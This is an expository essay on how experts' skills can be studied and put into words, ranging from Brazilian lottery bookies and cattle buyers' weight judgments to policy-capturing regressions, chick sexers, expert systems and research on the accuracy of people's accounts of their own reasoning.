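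The study concerns an ending in which only seven seeds remain. One player has three and the other has four, in a particular arrangement, and the player with three moves next. The experts at Praça d'Uril, a square in the city of Mindelo where men gather to play, stop playing at this point and give all seven seeds to the player with four.

Braz Dias and Braz Dias checked this against a computer database for Awari, a game with nearly the same rules. The database's makers had worked backwards from the final positions through about 889 billion others. The experts' claim matched the database, provided that both players made their best moves. When the researchers deliberately played the stronger side badly, the weaker side could capture all seven seeds. None of the players had mentioned that the theorem holds only against a competent opponent.

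This makes Uril a slightly odd example of a theorem-in-action. The players know who gets the seven seeds and will tell anyone who asks, but they left unsaid the assumption that nobody blunders. Because the players chose their opponents with care and sometimes refused to play against weak players or beginners, Braz Dias and Braz Dias infer that they held this assumption tacitly. But a good player may also refuse a beginner because the game would be dull. A more direct test would be to show an expert the seven seeds, tell him that a beginner is about to play the stronger side, and ask whether he would still stop. He might immediately say that stopping there assumes nobody blunders.

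### Bookies and their table

An inability to explain is easier to study when the researcher already knows the explanation. Brazil's *jogo do bicho*, or animal lottery, is such a case. It is illegal but common, and bookies take bets on street corners. Each draw produces five four-digit numbers, and the last two digits of each correspond to one of 25 animals. A bookie works from fixed payouts and only has to get the price of the bet right, whereas a racetrack handicapper has to estimate a horse's chances.

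Some of these prices depend on permutations, the different orders in which a set of things can be arranged. A customer can bet on 1234 alone or on all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, orders of its digits. If two of the digits are the same, swapping them changes nothing, so there are only 12 orders. Two pairs of equal digits give 6 orders, and three equal digits give 4. If the customer picks five different digits and bets on every four-digit number they can form without repeating a digit, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2, or 120, numbers. At 10 centavos each, he pays 12 reais.

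Analúcia Schliemann and Nadja Acioly studied 20 lottery bookies whose schooling ranged from none to eleven years. In *Mathematical Knowledge Developed at Work* (1989), they found that schooling had little to do with whether a bookie handled everyday bets correctly, but mattered more when he had to solve an unfamiliar problem or justify an answer. Schliemann also compared the bookies with 20 students who had just passed a university entrance exam. Silva (2016) reports in an undergraduate thesis, *Práticas profissionais e suas relações com a matemática*, that Schliemann concluded lottery work taught the bookies that a bet covers every possible order, but was not enough to teach them to list the orders systematically.

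To find how many ways a set of digits can be ordered, a bookie looks in a printed table, in the row for the number of digits and the column for the number that repeat. A student puts the same two numbers into a formula. Schliemann pointed out that neither has to understand why the answer is right. A student who cites the formula can sound as if he has explained the answer, and a teacher might accept it, but he may know no more about permutations than the bookie does.

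Silva began helping his father take bets at twelve. Nearly six years later, he was taught permutations in secondary school. He found them easy, though many of his classmates did not, and they helped him understand why some of the bets cost what they did. For his thesis, he interviewed six bookies in a small town in Pernambuco, the state whose capital is Recife. Nine had agreed to take part, but some dropped out, mostly because he wanted to record them.

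All six said that four different digits can be arranged in 24 orders. The table shows their answers for five digits, where the correct answer is 120, and how they explained their answers.

| Bookie | Schooling | Years taking bets | Five different digits | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished secondary school | 9 | No figure | Listed some orders, then cited the table |
| 2 | Eighth grade | 20 | 120 | The table |
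| 3 | Finished secondary school | 12 | 120 | Compared numbers with and without repeated digits, then cited the table |
| 4 | Sixth grade | 13 | Does not take this bet | A pair gives 12 |
| 5 | Fourth grade | 20 | 60 | Multiplication, then the table |
| 6 | Fourth grade | 20 | 120 | The table |

Bookie 5 could have reached his wrong answer, 60, in two ways. He said he multiplied, and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 gives 60 if the last step is left off. He may instead have remembered the wrong entry in the table, since five digits also form 60 numbers when two of the digits are the same. Bookie 2 made a mistake on another type of bet, and explained that he normally checked the table but did not have it with him.

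Silva concluded that the bookies with more schooling explained the game better and that all six relied heavily on memorised values. He based the first conclusion on comparing the first three bookies with the last three, whom he describes as less schooled and more experienced. But bookie 2 had spent 20 years in the trade, longer than bookie 4, and explained the game no more fully than the last three did. The difference comes mainly from bookies 1 and 3, who had finished secondary school. They may explain bets well because of what they learned there, or people who stay at school may also be more willing to talk to a student who is recording them.

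### How the question affects the answer

Silva asked each bookie how he would explain the number of orders to a customer, and several said they would show the customer the table. Silva takes this as a sign that they could not justify the number. But a customer at a betting stall wants to know that he is paying the right price, and a printed table shows him that better than an explanation of permutations would. Bookie 6 added that people who place this bet already know how it works. These answers do not show whether the bookies could have justified the number.

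Silva also asked the bookies which topics in mathematics they used at work. None of them mentioned permutations or combinations, including the two who had finished secondary school. Bookie 1 said that it was all numbers, with multiplying, dividing and adding, but that he could not name the topic. Bookie 3 said that he used nothing from school and that the game had its own rules. Yet bookie 3 knew which features of a number change how many orders its digits have. When Silva gave him 1134, he said that it has 12 orders because of the pair, and that 1131 has only four because three digits are the same. He lacked a word that only a school would have taught him. If Silva had asked only about topics, he might have concluded that neither man understood the bets.

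The least schooled bookies did better when the question was about money. Silva asked how a customer could bet two reais. Bookie 5, who had left school after the fourth grade, fully explained in the terms of the game why two different bets each cost that much. In the first, the customer puts 40 centavos on his four-digit number for each of the five prizes. In the second, he puts 20 centavos on the full number for each prize, which makes one real, and another 20 centavos on its last three digits for each prize, which makes the other real.

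Bookie 1, who had finished school, did less well at first, saying that he did not understand why the 20-centavo bet came to two reais and that this was simply the price he had learned. He kept talking, tried it with 10 centavos, and found the reason himself. If Silva had moved on after the first sentence, he would have recorded a bookie who could not explain the price. The bookie's later explanation is correct, but it cannot describe how he had priced the bet until then, because he had only just thought of it.

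A bookie can also understand a bet's payout without understanding its odds. Bookie 6 knew at once that one real on a number and its last three digits pays 5,600 reais if the full number comes up, with 5,000 for the number and 600 for the last three digits. He put the customer's chance of winning at about 50% on the first prize and 90% over all five. The actual chance of hitting the full number is 1 in 10,000 on the first prize and roughly 1 in 2,000 over five. He had never needed the odds in 20 years of paying out on these bets, so he hadn't learned through his work that his estimates were wrong.

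### Numbers they had not met before

Terezinha Nunes Carraher studied building foremen, who regularly read plans drawn to a few standard scales, such as 1:50 and 1:100. She showed them plans without a stated scale, told them one real length and asked them to work out others. Some plans used scales the foremen did not meet on site, such as 1:40. Foremen who tried one familiar scale after another could not solve these, but others worked out what one centimetre represented. If a 2-metre wall is 5 cm long on the plan, each centimetre represents 40 cm, and the other lengths can be calculated from that. Foremen with almost no schooling could do this too, so people can learn a general method outside the classroom.

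In Schliemann's *Escolarização formal versus experiência prática na resolução de problemas*, 15 professional carpenters did better than 28 apprentices at calculating from a drawing how much wood they would need to build five beds. The professionals had between zero and six years of school, and the apprentices had at least six. Silva reports that the apprentices applied ready-made formulas and did not ask what had gone wrong when the result was off. The professionals had more experience with both building beds and doing sums, so the comparison does not isolate skill at arithmetic. The same person can also use both school and street methods. The candy sellers in Saxe's study used their street methods on school problems, and those who went to school used a little of what they had learned there when selling.

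All these groups were small. The smallest was also the most famous, the five children who gave the 63 answers in the Recife streets, and one unusual child could have shifted the percentages a good deal. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, a working paper by economists, makes this criticism and adds that few researchers had asked whether market arithmetic works on unfamiliar problems.

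The group's later study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers again posed as customers and asked for awkward quantities, such as 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kg of onions at 15. The child had to work out that these cost 16 and 21 rupees, then give 163 in change from a 200-rupee note. Nearly all the children managed such sales, and memorised prices did not explain their success. They also solved spoken problems about goods they were not selling, as long as the problems had a concrete setting. They did badly on school-style written sums, even when these were easier. The 471 schoolchildren with no market experience did better than the working children on simple written sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market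 problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

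## Judging an animal by eye, and recovering the judge's rule from outside

The children in Kolkata and Delhi knew how many kilos of onions they were selling because the customer had asked for that amount. A cattle buyer in one of the older barns had to estimate a calf's weight by eye before he could multiply. Where the ring is a scale, he doesn't have to estimate the weight, but he still has to decide by eye how good the animal is and how much a pound of it is worth to him.

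A *cue* is a piece of information a judge can use, such as the width of an animal's back. The buyer gets dozens of cues from one look at a calf and turns them into a single number. The neighbour who wanted to know how he multiplied could read him four procedures to choose from, but nobody has such a list for judging a calf by eye. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the rule from the judge's decisions.

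### How close the eye comes

*Guessing the ring* describes how its writer taught himself to judge cattle as a boy at a small auction in Lineville, Alabama. He guessed each animal's weight, price per pound and total price as it came in, and after each lot somebody chalked the real figures on a board. By middle school he could guess the price per pound to within a nickel. He can name some of his cues. For example, he noticed that thin, long-legged heifers sold for less than sturdy ones of the same weight. To find out how he used these cues, he is collecting the auction's sale records, about fifteen thousand so far, and plans to compare a statistical model with his own judgment at age twelve.

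Smallholders, who rarely have a scale to check themselves against, do much worse. According to *A farmer-friendly tool for estimation of weights of pigs*, farmers in Uganda underestimated the weight of 83% of their pigs. Their guesses for pigs of 50 to 60 kg, the usual market weight, were 15.5 kg too low on average. Depending on the size of the pig, 8% to 21% of their guesses came within a tenth of the true weight, compared with 31% to 59% of estimates from a formula based on heart girth, the distance round the chest just behind the front legs. Much of the farmers' error was consistent, since the average guess was 24% to 32% too low at the three sizes for which the study gives a figure. Adding 40% to every guess would have brought those averages to within about 6% of the true weight, but it would not have reduced the scatter of the guesses.

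*Use of body linear measurements to estimate liveweight of crossbred dairy cattle*, a study of animals on small farms in Kenya, cites an earlier finding that farmers misjudged their animals' weight by 46.9%. That would be about 114 kg for the average animal in the newer study, where an equation based on girth came within 26 kg.

None of these farmers was a professional buyer, and sources differ on how well experienced people judge weight. *Accuracy of heart girth tapes in the estimation of weights* notes that both vets and farmers vary in how well they judge cattle, and that most people guess low. A review of camera systems, *Computer Vision for Cattle Health and Welfare Monitoring*, describes experienced handlers' estimates as reasonably accurate when there is no scale. *Monitoring Pig Structural Soundness and Body Weight in Pork Production Systems* calls visual estimates of pigs subjective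 and inconsistent, with accuracy that depends on the experience of the staff. A buyer who has checked thousands of guesses against a scale is probably far better than a farmer with three cows, but these sources don't give a figure for the difference.

Cameras give some idea of how much an animal's shape reveals about its weight. The system in *Automated monitoring of dairy cow body condition, mobility and weight* had an error of 6.1% across 185 cows. When it estimated the weight of the same cows several times within an hour, its readings for one cow varied by 43 kg on average. *Beef Cattle Body Weight Estimation Based on Dual-View RGB Images* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only ordinary colour photographs from above and from the side, which is roughly what a buyer in a tiered seat sees.

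Weight is one of the easier things to judge. For a thesis in the 1960s, Vitlo asked beef judges to estimate two features of the carcass while the animal was still alive. They did well on the loin-eye area, the cross-section of the large muscle along the back, and gave similar answers when they judged again. They did badly on the percentage of preferred cuts. In 1963 no judge's estimates of that percentage had a reliable relation to the truth, yet two of the judges repeated their own estimates closely, which means they were consistently applying a poor rule. Another thesis, *Visual scores and skeletal measurements of slaughter steers*, criticizes some buyers and show judges for relying on criteria of doubtful accuracy, such as the height and length of the body. A judge's confidence is not much of a guide either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report only a modest correlation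 between people's claims to expertise and their performance.

### Galton's ox

The most famous figure on judging cattle by eye comes from a crowd's guesses, which the English statistician Francis Galton reported in "Vox Populi", a 1907 article in *Nature*. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The middle guess among the 787 legible tickets was 1,207 lb, less than 1% above the actual weight of 1,198 lb.

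The result is weak evidence of what an expert can do. Some entrants were butchers and farmers, while others had no particular knowledge of cattle, and the tickets don't show which were which. The guesses were still good, with half of them between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, within about 3% of the true weight. But each entrant judged only one ox, once, so any one close guess could have been skill or luck.

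Combining guesses helps because some are too high and others too low. If one visitor says 1,170 lb and another says 1,230, each is about 30 lb out, but their average is 2 lb out. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) explains that the average of a panel's forecasts nearly always beats the panel's average member, and that the gain depends on how expert the members are and how independent their errors are. A less expert panel can beat a more expert one whose members all make the same mistakes. Buyers at a ring watch one another bid, so their errors are probably less independent than those of people filling in tickets.

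Wild guesses also distort the average. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that experts' percentage errors include so many huge ones that averages settle slowly, if at all, as more guesses are added. If one visitor in Plymouth had written 12,000 lb instead of 1,200, the average would have risen by almost 14 lb, while Galton's middle guess would hardly have moved.

### Fitting an equation to one buyer

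To learn about one buyer, a researcher needs many judgements from him. *Policy capturing* means estimating statistically how much weight a judge gives to each cue. The researcher first decides which cues might matter and measures them on every animal. The buyer then judges the animals one by one, without explaining himself. Finally the researcher runs a regression, which finds the equation whose answers lie closest to the buyer's:

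judgement = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bkxk

Each x is a cue, and its weight b is how much the judgement changes when that cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant b0 sets the general level. Some versions add a term e for whatever the equation misses.

Suppose a buyer estimates the weight of four steers, and a researcher has measured their heart girth and length.

| Heart girth | Length | Buyer's estimate | Equation's answer |
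|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in | 50 in | 600 lb | 597.5 lb |
| 60 in | 54 in | 650 lb | 652.5 lb |
| 64 in | 50 in | 680 lb | 682.5 lb |
| 64 in | 54 in | 740 lb | 737.5 lb |

The two steers with the larger girth average 710 lb in his estimates and the other two 625 lb. Four inches of girth are therefore worth 85 lb to him, or 21.25 lb an inch. The same comparison for length gives 13.75 lb an inch. The equation is then

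estimate = −1,365 + 21.25 × girth + 13.75 × length

and it comes within 2.5 lb of him every time. A real study would use many more animals, since four can fit an equation by luck. It would also allow for how much each cue varies. In a herd where all the steers have much the same girth but differ greatly in length, length would account for most of the differences between his estimates, even though an inch of it counts for less.

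### Corn judges and pig judges

Henry A. Wallace, who later became Vice President of the United States, did this with corn in 1923, before the method had a name. Corn shows gave prizes to handsome ears, but Wallace had doubted since boyhood that such ears made the best seed. In "What Is in the Corn Judge's Mind?" he analyzed experienced judges' ratings of several hundred ears, along with measurements of the ears and the yields they later produced as seed. Using path coefficients, which are closely related to regression weights, he found that the judges paid most attention to the length of the ear and that their ratings were only weakly related to yield. The judges may not have been entirely to blame, because an ear's appearance reveals little about its yield.

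*A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) reanalyses a 1978 experiment by Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau in which seven expert livestock judges rated the breeding quality of gilts, or young female pigs. In one part, each judge rated 128 gilts described only by 11 cues. In the other, he rated gilts in eight photographs, scored each one on the same 11 cues, then repeated both steps. A cue counted as used if its relation to the judge's ratings was statistically significant, meaning too strong to be easily explained by chance. By that test, the judges appeared to use 10.1 cues on average with the descriptions and 0.9 with the photographs, where four of the seven appeared to use none.

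Phelps and Shanteau attributed the gap to correlations among the cues. They had designed the descriptions so that the cues were uncorrelated. A long gilt was as likely to be narrow as wide, so the effect of each cue could be seen separately. In real pigs, good features tend to occur together. If length and width nearly always rise together, a judge can look at one and learn most of what he would have learned from the other. Even if he looks at both, a regression can't easily separate their effects.

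The formula for the uncertainty of a weight, its *standard error*, shows how large this effect can be:

SE = (sd of judgements ÷ sd of cue) × √[(1 − R²_judge) ÷ ((1 − R²_cue)(m − k − 1))]

Here sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, m is the number of judgements and k is the number of cues. R²_judge is the share of the variation in the judgements that the equation accounts for, and R²_cue is the share of one cue's variation that the other cues predict. R²_cue is 0 when the cues are uncorrelated; if it rises to 0.9, 1 − R²_cue drops to 0.1 and the standard error becomes about 3.2 times as large, so a weight that was clearly above zero may no longer be distinguishable from it.

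Beckstead objects that the number of judgements also differed. With 11 cues in one regression, m − k − 1 is 116 for 128 judgements and 4 for 16. That difference alone would make the standard error more than five times as large with 16 judgements. He used the published results to calculate how strongly each cue was related to each judge's ratings. The relation was stronger with the photographs in 35 of the 77 combinations of judge and cue. Judge 7 went from 11 significant cues to none, although his typical cue mattered slightly more in the photographs than in the descriptions.

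Beckstead's numbers make it hard to believe that the experts ignored nearly everything in the pictures, but they don't establish that the experts used ten cues when judging the photographs. The written descriptions listed all 11 cues, which may have prompted the judges to consider some they would normally pass over. And because the photographs showed only eight pigs, many different sets of 11 weights would fit a judge's average ratings equally well.

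Counting significant cues is an unreliable way to describe a judge, because the count depends on how strict a threshold the analyst chooses. For 26 psychiatrists who used eight symptoms to decide whether to prescribe a drug, the average count was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on the threshold. Beckstead recommends testing an equation on cases that were not used to fit it. Neither the count nor this test shows whether the judges themselves would have named the same cues.

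### Why the equation can beat the judge

An equation fitted only to a buyer's guesses may be more accurate than the buyer. He might put the same steer at 640 lb in the morning and 670 lb after lunch, because he is tired or has just seen a very large bull. The equation gives the same figure both times because it reproduces his general rule without these inconsistencies.

If the wobble has nothing to do with the true weight, the gain follows a simple rule:

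judge's accuracy = equation's accuracy × R

Accuracy here means the correlation with the truth, and R is the correlation between the judge's answers and the equation's. If the equation's accuracy is 0.60 and R is 0.9, the judge's accuracy is 0.54. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found a gain of this kind with 29 clinicians, who used personality test results to decide whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Their judgements correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses on average, and the equations fitted to them correlated 0.31. Experts probably have less to gain than beginners, since they used information more consistently than novices in Ogilvie's experiments on judgement.

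Part of the equation's success has little to do with the judge, because when several cues point roughly the same way, almost any sensible set of weights ranks the cases in much the same order. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models" (1979), Robyn Dawes reported that weighting every cue equally produced a correlation of 0.34 on Goldberg's cases, better than either the clinicians or their equations.

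The judge beats the equation when he notices something the researcher did not measure. A buyer will mark down a limping steer, but an equation based only on girth and length will not. The buyer's knowledge then shows up in the statistics as random error. In *Guessing the ring*, the writer says he is most curious about the lots where his model loses to his younger self, perhaps for this reason.

### A good fit is not a procedure

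The buyer could have estimated the four steers' weights by multiplying, even though an equation that only adds comes within 2.5 lb of his estimates. Farmers with a tape measure often use the rule girth × girth × length ÷ 300, which gives 600, 648, 683 and 737 lb for these steers. Rounded to the nearest ten, those are his four estimates.

A small calf would reveal which rule he uses. If its girth is 40 inches and its length 36, the farmers' rule gives 192 lb, while the additive equation gives −20 lb. The two are harder to tell apart on animals of similar size, because a straight line passes close to most smooth curves within a narrow range. Researchers who want to know the procedure therefore have to include unusual animals. Even then, they might not be able to distinguish a buyer who applies a formula from one who compares the steer with a hundred others he remembers, since both would raise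 their estimates for a longer animal.

Some judges combine cues in a way that simple addition cannot reproduce. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth prospects of stocks described on 11 factors. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the level of another. Similarly, a cattle buyer might accept thin ribs on a big-framed calf that could put on weight, but not on a small one. A judge may also demand a minimum on every cue, so that excellent muscle cannot make up for bad feet. Ogilvie found that when mistakes had serious consequences, a model with such minimums accounted for people's judgements as well as an additive one did. Since different rules can fit the same decisions, we cannot tell from the fit alone which one the judge follows.

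Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker made the boldest claim about such combinations in "A Day at the Races" (1986). They studied 30 men who regularly went to a harness-racing track and classed as experts the 14 who could predict from the printed form which horses would start at the shortest odds. Each man then estimated the odds for 50 pairings of an unnamed horse with a standard rival. The experts' estimates fitted an equation in which several cues multiplied one another's effects, and the non-experts relied less on such combinations. IQ was unrelated to the complexity of a man's reasoning, and experts with low IQs used more complex reasoning than non-experts with high IQs.

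Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry challenged this in 1988, questioning both the measure of expertise and the statistics behind the conclusion about IQ. Ceci and Liker defended their findings in a reply. With only 14 experts, the study could easily have missed even a moderate correlation between expertise and IQ. The experts were also chosen for how well they predicted odds, which depend on how other people bet, so they may have understood the betting crowd without being any better at picking winners. Seven cues form 21 pairs, and an analyst who tests enough products of cues on 50 judgements will find a few that fit by chance. The study makes it plausible that men with little academic ability can weigh a horse's record in an intricate way, but it doesn't show that they multiply in their heads.

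### When an outsider finds the words

Poultry farmers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers open the chick's vent and look inside for less than half a second. They sort about a thousand chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy. Philosophers and writers on skill often cite them as experts who cannot say what they see.

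In "Sexing Day-Old Chicks" (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tried to put chick sexers' skill into words. With help from a veteran sexer, they found that most of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look and which shape to look for. They asked people who had never done the job to identify the sex of chicks in 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult cases. The novices got 60.5% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They then read a short instruction explaining where to find a small structure in the vent and that it bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. On the same pictures in a different order, they got 84% right, about as well as a group of professionals did.

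The novices also began to find the same pictures difficult as the professionals did, which suggests that both groups were now using similar information. But judging photographs is only part of the job. A professional must also hold a struggling chick, open the vent correctly and decide at once, and nobody learned to do that from a page of text. Most real chicks are also easier than the ones in the pictures, and the last few per cent of accuracy may take years. Still, novices could use the central distinction as soon as somebody explained it. Researchers have since tried the same approach with a chess program, extracting concepts from it and teaching them to grandmasters.

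Vets learn to class a cow as bright or dull by having their verdicts corrected, as the blog Oddly Influenced describes from the experience of the writer's wife, Dawn, who taught final-year students at the University of Illinois. The students examine their animals in the morning and write down a verdict, and Dawn then goes from stall to stall. She tells one student that her cow is dull because it isn't cleaning its nose with its tongue. At the next stall, a student has marked a cow as dull for the same reason, but Dawn says it is bright because its ears are perky. The students keep revising their rules until, after some weeks and many cows, they can see that a cow is dull without them.

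The writer doubts that Dawn uses a rule about ears. He suspects that she sees a bright cow and, when a student challenges her, looks for a reason and picks whatever stands out. The remark about the ears would still be useful, because it tells the student where to look while learning from examples. He admits that the vets could equally be applying a long list of rules without being aware of it, but he prefers to believe them when they say the rules have gone. Someone could test this with Biederman and Shiffrar's approach, by filming a few hundred cows, finding out which signs predict the vets' verdicts, and teaching those signs to people who have never been in the ward. If these people then agreed with the vets, the vets' judgment could be put into words. If they didn't, brightness may depend on too many signs at once for a short instruction to capture.

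Livestock judging contests treat giving reasons as a separate skill. Contestants rank a class of animals and then explain their ranking aloud. Mississippi State University Extension (2026) promises young people that they will learn both to make decisions and to defend them in a logical, well-organised manner. According to Northeast Community College's *Young livestock judging team improving as season progresses* (2024), a contestant who ranks the official judge's last-placed goat first can still earn plenty of points for justifying the choice. A teenager can therefore become good at explaining a ranking without becoming equally good at ranking. The points for ranking depend on agreement with the official judge, who may also be wrong.

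### Rules for a machine

In the 1970s, computer scientists wanted experts' rules for *expert systems*, programs that apply a long list of IF–THEN rules much like those in Anderson's theory of skill. They hoped to get the rules by asking specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, showed that this could work in a narrow field. Its builders ran it on cases, and when doctors disagreed with it, they asked the doctors what was wrong and added or changed a rule. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

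But the rules came slowly. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called the acquisition of knowledge its critical bottleneck. Specialists could easily state general rules, but then a new case would reveal an exception they had not mentioned. Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice* describes how the writer's technical lead, Hieu, could sketch the simplest workable design for a program within minutes of hearing what a client wanted. Hieu said he planned first around any connection to outside software, because such connections were risky. But he had not worried about the calendar connection, because he had used it before. He had never used the inventory connection, but he ignored that too, because the client might change it later. A program with only his first rule would have been wrong about two of the three connections.

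Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, had the same trouble with aircraft maintenance. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the US military wanted to enter Israeli repair logs into a database, and hoped that a program could eventually replace the maintenance officers who interpreted them. As Commoncog reports from a podcast interview, Klein could fill in about 80% of the forms himself by following rules. The rest had gaps or errors, so he asked the officers how they handled those. One explanation started from the size of the damage and the fact that the plane had flown again two days later. Repairs would have taken a week or two if certain lines had been cut, so whatever hit the plane must have missed them, and that showed its path through the aircraft. The Air Force gave up on replacing the officers.

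The officers could explain their reasoning once they had a particular form in front of them. No list of rules included that reasoning because nobody would think to write a rule for that form in advance. Colburn and Aitken also gave their best accounts after a particular number had caused them trouble.

Klein and his colleagues turned this into an interview technique, the *critical decision method*. The interviewer asks the expert for one real incident in which his skill made a difference, and together they work out what happened and when. They then go back over each decision, and the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at that point, what he expected to happen next, and what a beginner would have missed. The interviewer may also change a detail and ask whether the expert would have acted differently.

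Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in 1993 with nurses who looked after premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, and tended to attribute this to experience or intuition. When they went through individual cases, they named many specific signs, some of which the medical literature did not mention. Such a list can still include reasons that a nurse thought of afterwards and had not used at the time. Comparing the signs with the records of babies who did and did not fall ill would show which ones predict infection, but not which ones the nurses had used, since a sign can predict infection even if no nurse ever looked at it.

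## When people's accounts of their own thinking are accurate

A nurse who names a sign she never used may be sincere. She may remember that the baby worried her but not why, so she names something that would worry any nurse. People cannot trace where many of their thoughts came from. When they recall their mother's maiden name, for example, the name comes to them, but they cannot say how they found it.

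People answer much more fluently when asked why they took a job or why they like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often know no more about the process in these cases than they do with the name. They fill the gap with a plausible cause, drawn from general knowledge about why people do things. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people usually enjoy parties, then checked that none of his enemies had come. He sincerely feels that he is looking inward.

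A cattle buyer could, in the same way, say he passed on a pen of calves because they were thin. They were thin, and buyers are supposed to dislike that, but he might have bought them if they hadn't come in right after a much better pen.

### Stockings, detergents and a cold teacher

A researcher has to know the real reason for a choice to tell when someone gives a wrong one. Nisbett and Wilson, posing as market researchers, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with smells. They guessed that people looked from left to right and, as shoppers do,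 put off choosing until they had seen the later pairs.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across the eight hints, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the hint.

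People can also get cause and effect backwards. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them dislike him, although only his warmth differed between the versions. A buyer who distrusts a seller might likewise find fault with the cattle's legs, then give the legs as his reason for not bidding.

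### Observers who give the same explanations

If people explain themselves from general knowledge, an outsider with the same knowledge should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts between files: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. The researchers also asked observers who had never seen a file how such facts would affect their own judgment of an applicant.

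The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The real effect of a fact is how much the ratings differed between readers whose file included it and readers whose file did not.

| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
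| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows that grades should count and spilled coffee should not. The observers were just as accurate (0.98), so the readers' success does not show that they had observed their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report proves awareness only if the person does better than an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

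The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only five averages, one for each fact. Each woman also read only one file, so to say how much the coffee had affected how much she liked the applicant, she had to imagine how she would have rated the applicant without it. She could get that wrong even with perfect access to her own thoughts. Critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistical test and found clear signs that the women knew something about their own judgements.

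### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch an individual giving a false reason. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

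Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they said they had noticed when questioned afterwards, the total was at most 26%. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most people then explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. A few explanations did fit the original face. One person kept some of the real reason, praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different woman who looked solemn.

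Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people may also invent their reasons for ordinary choices, since participants explained the switched photographs much as they explained their real choices. But a person with a true reason and a person without one might sound alike, because there are only so many things to say about a pretty face. The experiment shows that people can invent a reason without noticing, but it didn't measure how often they do so when nobody has switched the photographs.

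### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known defence of verbal reports in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) and a later book, *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can report whatever is in working memory at the time, and that most of the well-known failures came from asking people for other information. They recommended asking people to say whatever passes through their minds during a task, without explaining it. If the task takes only a few seconds, people can do this immediately afterwards, while the thoughts are still easy to recall.

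Ericsson and Simon distinguished three ways of reporting one's thinking aloud. Someone who adds numbers by saying them silently only has to say them aloud. Someone who pictures an abacus has to put the picture into words, which may slow him down but shouldn't change his steps. Someone who has to explain his steps must think about something new, which may change how he does the task. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies in 2011, and their results support the distinction. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people performed, but they tended to do better when they had to describe or explain their thinking.

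This conflicts with Nisbett and Wilson less than one might expect. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and can report the intermediate results of their thinking, but denied that these results are the process itself. An acquaintance told them he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He had reported one step accurately, but he couldn't say how he had recalled his uncle's name. They also conceded that none of their studies had interrupted people during a task or coached them to watch their own thinking.

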